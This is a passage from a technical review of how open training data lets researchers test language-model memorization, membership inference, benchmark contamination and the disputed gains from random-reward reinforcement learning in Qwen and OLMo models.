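The likelihood ratio of a flag is 3.8 in every row, so the difference between rows comes entirely from how common members were among the candidates. Even if an attack caught all 200 members in the first row, only 17% of its flags would be correct. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) also found that, for models trained on images and shopping records, flags often became much less reliable when members made up 10% or less of the candidates.

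Evidence about a collection of documents is much stronger than evidence about a single document, because the variation between documents averages out. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection. The test still requires a good comparison model and similar documents known to be absent from the training data. Without those documents, an investigator could easily mistake training on similar papers for training on the collection itself. Training on some arXiv papers also raised the probability the model assigned to arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted, and this effect was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper.

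### Copies, corpus size and timing

In ordinary web data, it is hard to tell whether a model recites a sentence because the sentence appears many times or because it is simple. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by randomizing how often certain texts appeared in the training data. The researchers trained pairs of fully open models at two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both models in a pair had the same web data, but one also received book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, each inserted between 0 and 256 times. The researchers also removed 7,540 documents that already matched an inserted text, so that their counts would be right.

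The table gives the AUC of a simple attack that uses only the loss, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies in the training data | Passages from little-known books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Recitation also increases with the number of copies. With 16 copies of a biography in the training data, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could supply a missing personal detail with nearly 100% accuracy if the prompt contained most of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only the person's name.

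The number of copies is not enough to predict what a model will remember. The same number of copies left a weaker memory in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and larger models memorized texts after fewer copies than smaller ones. Timing also matters: Wei and colleagues found that the final model had not memorized texts inserted only during the first quarter of training, and that inserting them only during the last quarter led to more memorization than spreading them throughout. Banaei and colleagues likewise found that documents inserted early in midtraining had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. A model's failure to recite a text is therefore weak evidence that the text was absent from the training data.

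The answer can also depend on how memorization is defined. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues could detect a difference in loss for Wikipedia passages with four copies, but a test of verbatim recitation showed a difference only at 16 copies or more. The two sides in a copyright dispute could therefore each choose the measure that favors them.

### Reciting text that was not in the data

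Liu and colleagues tested whether a model that recites 50 tokens exactly must have trained on them. They trained models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then tested each model on the first 50 tokens of every training document and collected the passages it completed exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 of them. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

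The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages word for word. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reproduced the effect with OLMo 2 in one of its experiments.

Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for a random sample of the surviving passages and found near-copies of every one. A difference of only a few characters is enough for a near-copy to escape an exact search. When they deleted everything that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the share that survived fell to about 1%. Most of the remaining passages were predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model producing a distinctive text on its own.

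So models can recite text that has no exact copy in their training data, but there is little evidence that they can recite text that has no near-copy there either. Zhang and colleagues are right that a model is very unlikely to produce a long, distinctive passage by chance. Reciting one therefore shows that the model trained on the passage or on something very close to it, but it doesn't show which document the passage came from. For example, a model could have learned a paragraph of a novel from quotations on fan sites.

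Liu and colleagues could not have settled this without a known corpus. They needed it to rule out exact copies and to retrain without the passages. They also had to search it to reach the ordinary explanation, that near-copies were responsible.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues produced the effect on purpose. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen, including a post about how language models split text into tokens, and fine-tuned open-weight models on up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete the original post exactly from versions with half the tokens replaced at random. A dishonest developer could train on test questions this way and still truthfully report that the training data shared no long word sequences with the test. An overlap statistic is therefore a poor substitute for letting outsiders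 search the data.

### Searching trillions of tokens

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that takes a response from an OLMo model and finds the parts that appear word for word in the model's training data. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from all stages of training.

Scanning the whole corpus for each phrase would take far too long, so the developers built an index in advance. It lists every position in the corpus, ordered by the text that starts there, much as a dictionary orders words. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so a computer can find them by repeatedly halving the list. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions down to one. If the whole phrase is not in the corpus, the entries on either side of where it would be show how much of its beginning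 does appear. The tool therefore needs only one search for each starting point in the response.

OLMoTrace then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them by relevance. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average for a response of roughly 450 tokens. In one case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from a 2024 mathematics competition, and the tool found one line of the model's calculation word for word in the post-training data.

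Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against concluding that the matched text caused the output, which only retraining could establish. The tool also leaves out most of the shorter and more common matches, so text it does not highlight may still appear in the training data.

Exact matching has another weakness that is especially serious for code. A model may reproduce a function from its training data but rename the variables to suit the user's program. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving fragments too short to identify their source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this makes exact matching inadequate for tracing code. Its alternative uses a neural network to find 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks them with Winnowing, an established method for detecting plagiarism.

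The researchers tested their system by taking fragments from a public code dataset, randomly renaming some of the recurring words, and searching for the originals among 100,000 pieces of code. The system did about as well as Winnowing alone on fragments of 30 tokens, and up to 5.4% better on fragments of 60 tokens or more. It is also much faster on large datasets. But it cannot recognize code that does the same thing in a different way, and it works only if the training data is accessible. An exact search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model did not copy a program.

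### Recovering training data from the weights

When a developer releases a model's weights but not its training data, outsiders can sometimes extract part of the data from the model. *Extracting alignment data in open models*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, did this with post-training data, which developers often guard closely. Given suitably formatted prompts, open-weight models reproduced examples from the data used to train them to reason and behave safely. The researchers compared outputs with training examples by meaning and structure, so that trivial differences in wording would not hide a match. By this measure, the models leaked at least ten times as much data as people had believed. The recovered examples were good enough to train a new model.

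For alignment research, this is a partial substitute for disclosure. If a model reproduces an example of flattery from its fine-tuning data, that is evidence the developer trained it on flattery. But if no such example comes out, the data may still contain thousands. The recovered examples are also an uncontrolled sample, so they are a poor guide to how common any kind of example was in the data. And because the method counts matches in meaning, a researcher without the original dataset can't be sure whether the model is reproducing a training example or generating a new one in the same style.

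## Measuring how test items in the training data raise scores

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If a model has trained on those questions, its score may overstate how well it would do on new ones. Accusations of contamination often run together three questions that need different evidence:

- Are the test items, or equivalents of them, in the corpus?
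- How much did training on them raise the score?
- Did the model recall the answers, or did it learn something that also helps with other items? If it learned something, does that help only on this benchmark or on related tasks too?

Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that a test item can be in the training data without changing how the model answers, while a small hint that leaves no obvious textual match can change its answers.

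### Exact and semantic duplicates

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez et al., 2026) distinguishes two kinds of duplicate in training data. An exact duplicate contains a test item word for word, apart from formatting. A semantic duplicate differs in wording but teaches how to solve the test item. A more general problem counts as a semantic duplicate if the same method solves it and the test item.

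Their example is an exercise from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. It asks for a function that flattens a nested list, for instance turning [1, [2, [3]]] into [1, 2, 3]. MBPP's own solution keeps a stack of items it still has to process. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list. The two programs have little text in common, so a search for shared word sequences would miss the match. But a model that has learned either one can do the exercise.

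Whether semantic duplicates should count as contamination is debatable. Flattening a list is a standard exercise, and a model that learned it from ordinary code can do the task. The duplicates are mainly a problem when people treat the score as evidence of a broader ability, such as reasoning about unfamiliar programming problems.

### Searching Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched a random 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, and all of the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, for passages similar in meaning to test items. They used an embedding model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each test item, they took the closest 0.1% of passages in each dataset. The language model Gemini 3 Flash then judged 100 of these per dataset, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro rechecked the pairs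 that Flash had flagged.

They found semantic duplicates for every MBPP problem and for 76% of problems in CodeForces, a competitive programming benchmark. They found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries that a program builds from logical trees.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their percentages lower bounds because they searched so little of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates. This seems right for MBPP, where the closest passage was a duplicate for about 90% of the problems. The CodeForces figure is less certain. The closest passage was a duplicate for only 28% of those problems, and the share rose to 76% as the judge checked up to 100 passages per problem. With 100 checks, a false alarm rate of 1.4% would be enough to flag 76% of the problems even if none had a real duplicate. In a sample of 190 pairs that the researchers labelled by hand, the first judge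 wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates, so the result depends on how many false alarms the second judge removed. It is reassuring that the share of duplicates was close to zero among the least similar pairs and reached 60–85% among the most similar.

Developers usually try to remove test material before training, a step called decontamination. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published decontamination methods to the duplicate pairs they had found, to see how many pairs each method would have removed.

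| Method | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (50 shared characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (13-gram overlap) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tried, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these methods because Ai2 had already filtered the midtraining and post-training data for shared word sequences before the search began, which removed many of the duplicates that such a filter can catch. But the filters still leave many duplicates in the data. A developer can truthfully report having decontaminated its data even when the data still contains an equivalent of every item on a test.

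### A claim of clean data that outsiders refuted

ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver fills in a grid from a list of clues. Ai2 used it to evaluate Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues reported that they had removed items from the data for all three post-training stages if they matched at least half of the 8-token sequences in a test item from their evaluation sets.

Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct. Among puzzles with grids of 4 by 4 or larger, the share was at least 70%. A filter for shared word sequences should catch exact copies, so Ai2 probably made an error in applying it. Spiesberger and colleagues report that the Olmo team has since fixed the error.

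Outsiders could refute the claim that the training data contained no test items only because Ai2 had published the data. Spiesberger and colleagues worry that readers will think worse of Olmo 3 than of models whose data nobody can check, which would give developers a reason to keep their data private.

The search doesn't show how much the leak raised Olmo 3's score. The 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 18.0% on ZebraLogic after supervised fine-tuning, 28.4% after preference training and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues found no copies of the puzzles in the preference data, so they attribute the first increase to better reasoning. They say the second was probably due to training on the test, which is plausible. But the same reinforcement learning also raised the model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 20.4% to 32.5%, so some of the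 4.5-point increase on ZebraLogic may be real improvement.

Someone could test this by repeating the reinforcement learning stage without the puzzles. It would take less compute to compare the checkpoints from before and after that stage and see whether the model improved more on the leaked puzzles than on others of the same size. The sizes would have to match because larger puzzles leaked more often.

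### From 1% to 24% of MMLU

*Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) presents a fully open family of French and English models. It also reports a search of Ai2's training data for questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The search found 1% of the questions in the training data of the first OLMo and 24% in OLMo 2's.

These are rough estimates. The search looked for the exact question, so it missed copies with different formatting. It also counted generic questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which can appear anywhere. A question can also appear without its answer. In at least one case, OLMo 2's data included both, because an educational website in it had published much of MMLU's electrical engineering section with answers and explanations.

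Godey and colleagues suspect that the increase came from the quality filters that developers use to choose web pages. To test this, they hid 35 benchmark items among 99,965 ordinary web documents and ranked the whole collection with four filters. The filter used for OLMo 2 put every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents and these include every leaked test item, those items become 20 times as common in the data. The filter was trained partly on instructions with responses as examples of good text, and these look a lot like test questions. The researchers tested few items and trained no models on the filtered data, but their experiment offers a believable explanation of how contamination could increase without anyone intending it.

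Godey and colleagues then compared scores on the MMLU questions they had found in OLMo 2's data with scores on the rest. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the questions they had found, but so did one of the Gaperon models, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 8.4 points higher. OLMo 2's gap alone therefore can't show whether contamination raised its score. The questions may simply be easier, or copies may have spread so widely on the web that every developer collected them.

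A similar comparison on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a text, is a little more informative. Godey and colleagues found 19% of the HellaSwag items taken from the website WikiHow in OLMo 2's training data. OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model scored 4.3 points higher on these matched items than on all the WikiHow items, while the other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. If the other models' differences show how much easier the matched items are, OLMo 2's exposure could explain the remaining 2 to 4 points, approximately. But this estimate is observational, and the other models may have trained on the same pages.

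### Training with and without the test items

Ettinger and colleagues measured the effect directly in Olmo 3's midtraining stage. They did one run of 100 billion tokens on the decontaminated data and a matching run on the data before decontamination.

The original data contained a lot of test material, much of it from public datasets that other organizations had assembled. One of these, Flan, consists of benchmark items fitted into templates. Some datasets contained a benchmark's complete validation or test set. The first version of Ai2's filter missed SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, because of a processing error, and mishandled DROP, a similar test. The team fixed both problems before the final run.

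Removing the test material lowered the scores on some benchmarks and not on others:

- Scores fell substantially on DROP, on SQuAD and on Minerva, a set of maths problems.
- On a set of LeetCode programming problems, the model scored close to zero either way.
- On an easier multiple-choice version of SQuAD, scores were near the maximum either way.
- On GSM8K, which had leaked completely, the model did better after decontamination.

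The GSM8K result is the most surprising. Ettinger and colleagues cite the developers of Marin, another open model, who had seen the same result and attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked problems and the test.

The drops in score are also hard to interpret. Some of Ai2's development benchmarks use training questions as well as test questions, so the team removed both. For DROP, the team deleted more than 60,000 training examples. The score could have fallen because the model no longer had memorized answers to draw on, or because it had much less useful training on that type of question. Small differences could also be due to chance. Two midtraining runs of the 32-billion-parameter model with different random seeds scored 1.4 points apart on Ai2's average of maths tests.

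Ai2 focused on midtraining and long-context extension because earlier research had found that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Ai2 assumed that the model would mostly forget test items in the pretraining data, so those could remain.

### Ten experiments in one training run

*Train Once, Answer All*, by Sebastian Bordt and Martin Pawelczyk, tests that assumption in pretraining. Training a model from scratch for each question is expensive, so they ran ten experiments in a single training run. They retrained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens of Ai2's data, replacing 1.8% of the tokens with material for the experiments. They compared the result with Ai2's original model, which had the same setup without the changes. They also trained models of three other sizes, up to 2.7 billion parameters.

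The contamination experiment inserted benchmark questions with their correct answers, spread evenly over the training run. Four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by about 1 percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by about 19. So a test question that appears only a few times in the pretraining data may have almost no effect on the final score.

Bordt and Pawelczyk attribute the small effects to forgetting. During training, they saw the effect of the inserted questions fade as the model trained on other text, so Olmo 3's developers seem to have been reasonable in giving priority to the later stages. But the result comes from small models, and the previous section's evidence on memorization suggests that larger models retain more from the same number of copies. The result also covers only exact copies of questions, and a corpus with four copies of an MBPP exercise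 might contain thousands of functions that teach the same thing.

When ten experiments are run together, one could affect the results of another. For instance, maths problems inserted for one experiment might help the model with benchmark questions inserted for another. Bordt and Pawelczyk developed a test for such interactions that can be run before the main experiment. They continue training an existing model on the experimental data and measure whether the experiments depend on one another. They found negligible interactions among their ten experiments. The same test detected known dependencies between benchmarks, which suggests that it can detect real interactions. Five of the ten experiments also reproduced results that other researchers had obtained in separate runs.

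This makes pretraining experiments on contamination much cheaper. A team that can afford one run could vary the number of copies, the wording and the timing for several benchmarks at once, if it first checks the benchmarks for dependencies.

### Recall or narrow learning

A model that has only memorized test answers should improve only on the items it trained on, while a model that has learned to solve that type of problem should also improve on other items from the same test. Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether any improvement extended beyond the original test. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the step-by-step solutions for the training examples.

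The table gives accuracy in percent. Where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate, it gives the range.

| Duplicates used | Before | After: items with duplicates | After: other items | Related benchmark before | Related benchmark after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
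| ZebraLogic, semantic | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP, exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 | 67.0 |

The results differed across the three benchmarks. Exact copies of MBPP exercises helped mostly with those exercises, as we would expect from recall. On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves, so it had learned something about how to solve these mysteries and wasn't relying on remembered answers. Fine-tuning on passages that were only close to MuSR items in the embedding search made little difference. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates didn't help, and one kind lowered the score by more than 8 points. These results are hard to interpret because about half of the puzzles were already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

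Spiesberger and colleagues call an improvement "shallow generalization" if it extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that the improvements don't extend to related benchmarks is weak, as they acknowledge. The related benchmark for MuSR was TrueDetective, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model that is barely above chance might stay there even if its reasoning had improved. For ZebraLogic they used ARC-Challenge, whose science questions have little to do with logic puzzles. The most suitable comparison was for MBPP, because the related benchmark, HumanEval, is also a set of programming problems. The HumanEval score rose from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the improvement from semantic duplicates wasn't confined to the original benchmark in that case.

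Godey and colleagues deliberately continued training some Gaperon models on a mix that included benchmark test sets. The models became competitive on benchmarks, including some that were not in the mix, but the general quality of their writing declined somewhat.

### What happens at realistic rates

Fine-tuning only on duplicates exaggerates their effect, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of passages to an MBPP exercise were semantic duplicates of it, or 4 in every 10,000 training examples. To match this rate for MuSR, they wrote four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries and put these 500 examples into a fine-tuning set of 10,000. They then compared training on this set with training on 10,000 clean examples.

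After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored higher than the clean versions on the 125 mysteries that had no duplicates, by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The clean and contaminated versions of each Qwen model started from the same base model, so anything in its unpublished pretraining data affected both.

The Olmo 3 result is less certain than the other two. After five passes, the contaminated and clean models did not differ on these mysteries. By the tenth pass, the clean model's score had fallen from 57.4% to 51.0%, which accounts for part of the gap. The contaminated model's final score is only about 5 points higher than the clean model's score after five passes.

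"Realistic" also needs qualification. The rate comes from simple programming exercises, which are common in ordinary code, while MuSR had no natural duplicates in the data searched. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates, one type of puzzle made up 5% of the training set. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think for only two passes at the equivalent stage. The experiment shows that a modest share of semantic duplicates can raise scores on other items by around 10 points, but it doesn't measure how much they raised any model's published score.

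### Exposure as a treatment

Even these experiments don't fully separate recall from learning, since studying a solved problem can help with both. Singh designed tasks on which only recall can help. Each is a database query or a short Python function with one value missing, which the model chooses from four candidates. The right choice depends on a private list that assigns a value to the task's code name. Nothing in the task reveals that value, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

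Singh measured the effect of exposure with a controlled experiment. Singh split the 2,048 tasks into two halves, A and B. For each model and type of task, Singh trained two adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a fixed model), one on the answers to half A and the other on the answers to half B. Every task therefore has one adapter that was trained on its answer and one that was not, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't distort the comparison.

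Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points, from a baseline of about 25%, in tests with Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B. These effect sizes are specific to the setup, in which each answer appeared 64 times in the training data and Singh ran the adapters at scales of 0.28 to 0.44, well below full strength. Singh also used only one adapter per condition, so the results don't show how much the effects would vary between training runs. The experiment is more useful for showing that the method works than for estimating how much ordinary contamination raises scores.

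The improvement persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when the names of the tables and data fields changed (2.8 to 5.6 points). Since nobody could work out the answers, the improvement must come from recall. Researchers sometimes check for memorization by rewording a test and seeing whether the score drops. These results suggest that a model can pass such a check while still recalling answers. However, Singh's reworded tasks kept the same code names, which probably made recall easier than it would be with an ordinary paraphrase.

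### What a search can settle

A full search can settle whether a corpus contains exact copies of test items. Finding a semantic duplicate is good evidence that the corpus contains them too, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it doesn't. The result depends on how similar a passage must be to be reviewed and on who judges the match. For MuSR, Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of the post-training data for Olmo 3 Instruct, but 99% of the pretraining data remains unsearched.

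Claims about how much contamination raised a score require an experiment. The effects measured so far range from a slight drop, for GSM8K in Olmo 3's midtraining, to a gain of about 20 points, so no standard correction can be applied to contaminated scores. The effect depends on the number of copies of the test items, their format and the stage of training at which they appear.

To tell recall from narrow learning, researchers need items that the model did not train on and a related benchmark on which it scores well above chance. Benchmark builders can supply the first by keeping some items private, as Singh recommends. If a model does much better on the public items than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably memorized answers. But a private set won't reveal narrow learning. In the MuSR experiment, training on duplicates of half the mysteries raised scores on the other half by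 just as much, so a builder who had kept that half private would have seen no gap.

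## Judging contamination when the corpus is hidden

Outsiders found Ai2's mistake with ZebraLogic because they could search the training data. With most models, they have to infer contamination from the model's behavior. A dispute about Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, shows how hard this can be. Its weights are public but its corpus is not, and several research groups have offered different explanations for an odd result.

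### Random rewards that raise scores

In reinforcement learning with checkable answers, a response to a maths problem typically gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, scores each response relative to a group of responses to the same problem, say 16, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If 4 of the 16 are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in responses with positive scores more likely and those in responses with negative scores less likely.

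If a coin toss decides the rewards, right and wrong answers score the same on average, so the model should learn nothing. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of faulty reward programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) express the strength of the learning signal as 1 minus the share of wrong answers rewarded minus the share of right answers rejected. For a coin toss this is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so in theory the model will drift without improving.

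In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of maths problems and tested it on another, a benchmark of 500 problems called MATH-500. The model scored 49.4% before this training. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 points, rewarding answers at random added 21.4, and rewarding only wrong answers added 24.1. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Many researchers had tested new training methods mainly on Qwen models, so they could have credited a method with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

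### Recalled answers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized the MATH-500 test. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a version of LiveMathBench released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem.

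This is strong evidence that much of MATH-500 was in Qwen's corpus, but it doesn't show that recall caused the gain. To test that, Wu, Zhang and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced small gains at best, which faded on the longer problems.

However, the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in that their answers are often long decimals, which a language model almost never gets exactly right. The researchers had to give partial credit for close answers in the runs with correct rewards. Random rewards may have failed because the problems were hard for the model, whether or not it had seen them before.

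Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall inside the model. During training with uninformative rewards, Qwen assigned an increasingly high probability to the MATH-500 answers but got worse at predicting the full text. Llama and OLMo 2 got worse at both. Copying the trained model's internal activations into the original model restored much of the improvement, and the researchers traced the effect to a few middle layers. They could raise or lower the score by scaling particular neurons there.

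They interpret this as a circuit for retrieving memorized answers, but they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. A question the model had learned to work out would also meet that definition, so the experiment is better evidence of where the model changed than of whether it had memorized the answers.

### Habits the model already had

Shao and colleagues explain the result as training strengthening a useful habit, writing Python code. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run it. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and much less often when it used only words. Random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%.

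The researchers also made Qwen begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python," which raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Qwen also stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems changed, which would be impossible if it only recalled final answers.

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards can strengthen a habit because of clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one round of training can change a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6. For a token at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping never limits its increase. Random updates could therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, the improvement was no longer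 reliable.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute the clipping argument. In their runs, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and the same model often improved more without it. Even if clipping is responsible, it could have strengthened either a habit or the recall of memorized answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues accept the clipping argument but think clipping strengthened recall.

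### Gains on problems that had not leaked

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, propose that random rewards help when a model is already capable of the task, even if it has never seen the test. They measure capability by whether at least one of several attempts is right. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers. Operation and Cipher are sets of logic puzzles from a benchmark designed to depend little on prior knowledge.

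| Model | Test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 40.8 | 57.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Operation | 27.2 | 53.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cipher | 4.8 | 3.6 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MATH-500 | 32.5 | 26.8 | 38.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Operation | 60.4 | 69.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Cipher | 8.4 | 4.4 | 11.6 |

Neither Qwen nor Llama could complete any of the Operation puzzles from partial text, yet both improved with random rewards, so the effect isn't limited to Qwen. However, failing to complete a puzzle is weak evidence that it was absent from the training corpus, and neither model's corpus is public.

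Chen and colleagues also found gains in other models, including a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. They present this as evidence that contamination does not explain the gains, but they say that both the original Llama and R1 show signs of contamination on MATH-500.

The best evidence comes from a model whose corpus is public. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on newly generated arithmetic problems. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 2.5%, and training it with random rewards did little to improve its score. After 5 billion tokens of midtraining, it scored 13.5%, and training with random rewards sometimes raised its score much higher.

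The later checkpoint might have improved more only because it wrote better responses to learn from. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained both checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, in 16 repeated runs. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 points on average and reached 80% in its best run. The earlier one gained 0.6 points on average and never finished above 9.5%. The difference must therefore come from the checkpoints themselves.

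In another experiment, the researchers replaced the training questions with random tokens, leaving only the prompt's layout and the instruction to solve a maths problem. A checkpoint that started at 20.5% reached 68.5% in its best run. When they removed the instruction too, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

OLMo 2 can't have memorized answers to problems that did not exist when Ai2 trained it, so random rewards can produce large gains without leaked test questions. But the most impressive figures are from the best of many runs, and choosing that run requires knowing the right answers. The midtraining data may also have included semantic duplicates of these problems. Ai2 published that data, so other researchers can look for them.

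### What Qwen's corpus would settle

The completions already make it close to certain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on much of MATH-500, so a search of the corpus that confirmed this would add little. A search would be more useful for finding out how many copies of the problems there were, at which stage of training they appeared, and whether they came with worked solutions. It could also test Shao and colleagues' conjecture that the model trained on many solutions that used code.

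None of this would show how much of the 21.4-point gain was recall. The habit and recall explanations overlap, because a memorized solution can contain Python. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found such code in some of Qwen's answers to truncated problems. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to retrain the model without the MATH-500 problems but with the other solutions that use code, then apply random rewards again.

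Without Qwen's corpus, the closest substitute is an insertion experiment on OLMo 2. Researchers could midtrain one copy on data that includes the MATH-500 problems and answers, and another on data that includes code-based solutions to unrelated problems. They could then train both copies with random rewards and compare their gains on MATH-500. This would show what effect each kind of data can have, but not how much each contributed to Qwen's gain.

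### Random rewards as a check on Olmo 3

Ettinger and colleagues used random rewards as a negative control to check for contamination in Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models they made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. They reasoned that if pretraining or midtraining had included the test questions, random rewards would bring out the memorized answers and raise the scores. No benchmark improved, and some scores fell. They took this as evidence that they had removed the test material.

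A contaminated model may also fail to gain from random rewards, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on the same corpus as the 7-billion-parameter version, but it did not make similar gains in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Shao and colleagues did see it improve, though more slowly. Mao and colleagues' results also varied widely between runs of the same experiment, so someone who did only a few runs could easily miss an effect.

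Ai2 could run a positive control by adding the test questions to the midtraining data and checking whether random rewards then raise the score. If the score didn't rise, the original result would be weak evidence about contamination. A gain from random rewards would also be hard to interpret, since Mao and colleagues got gains on new problems. For Olmo 3, searching the published corpus is a more direct check.

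### Completing a truncated question

Partial-prompt completion gave the clearest evidence in the Qwen dispute. The table shows the percentage of problems each model completed exactly in tests by Wu, Zhang and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 60% | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown 80% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 60% | Llama 3.1 8B, shown 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 65.8 | 3.8 | 17.8 |
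| AMC | 42.2 | 55.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 56.7 | 0 | 13.3 |
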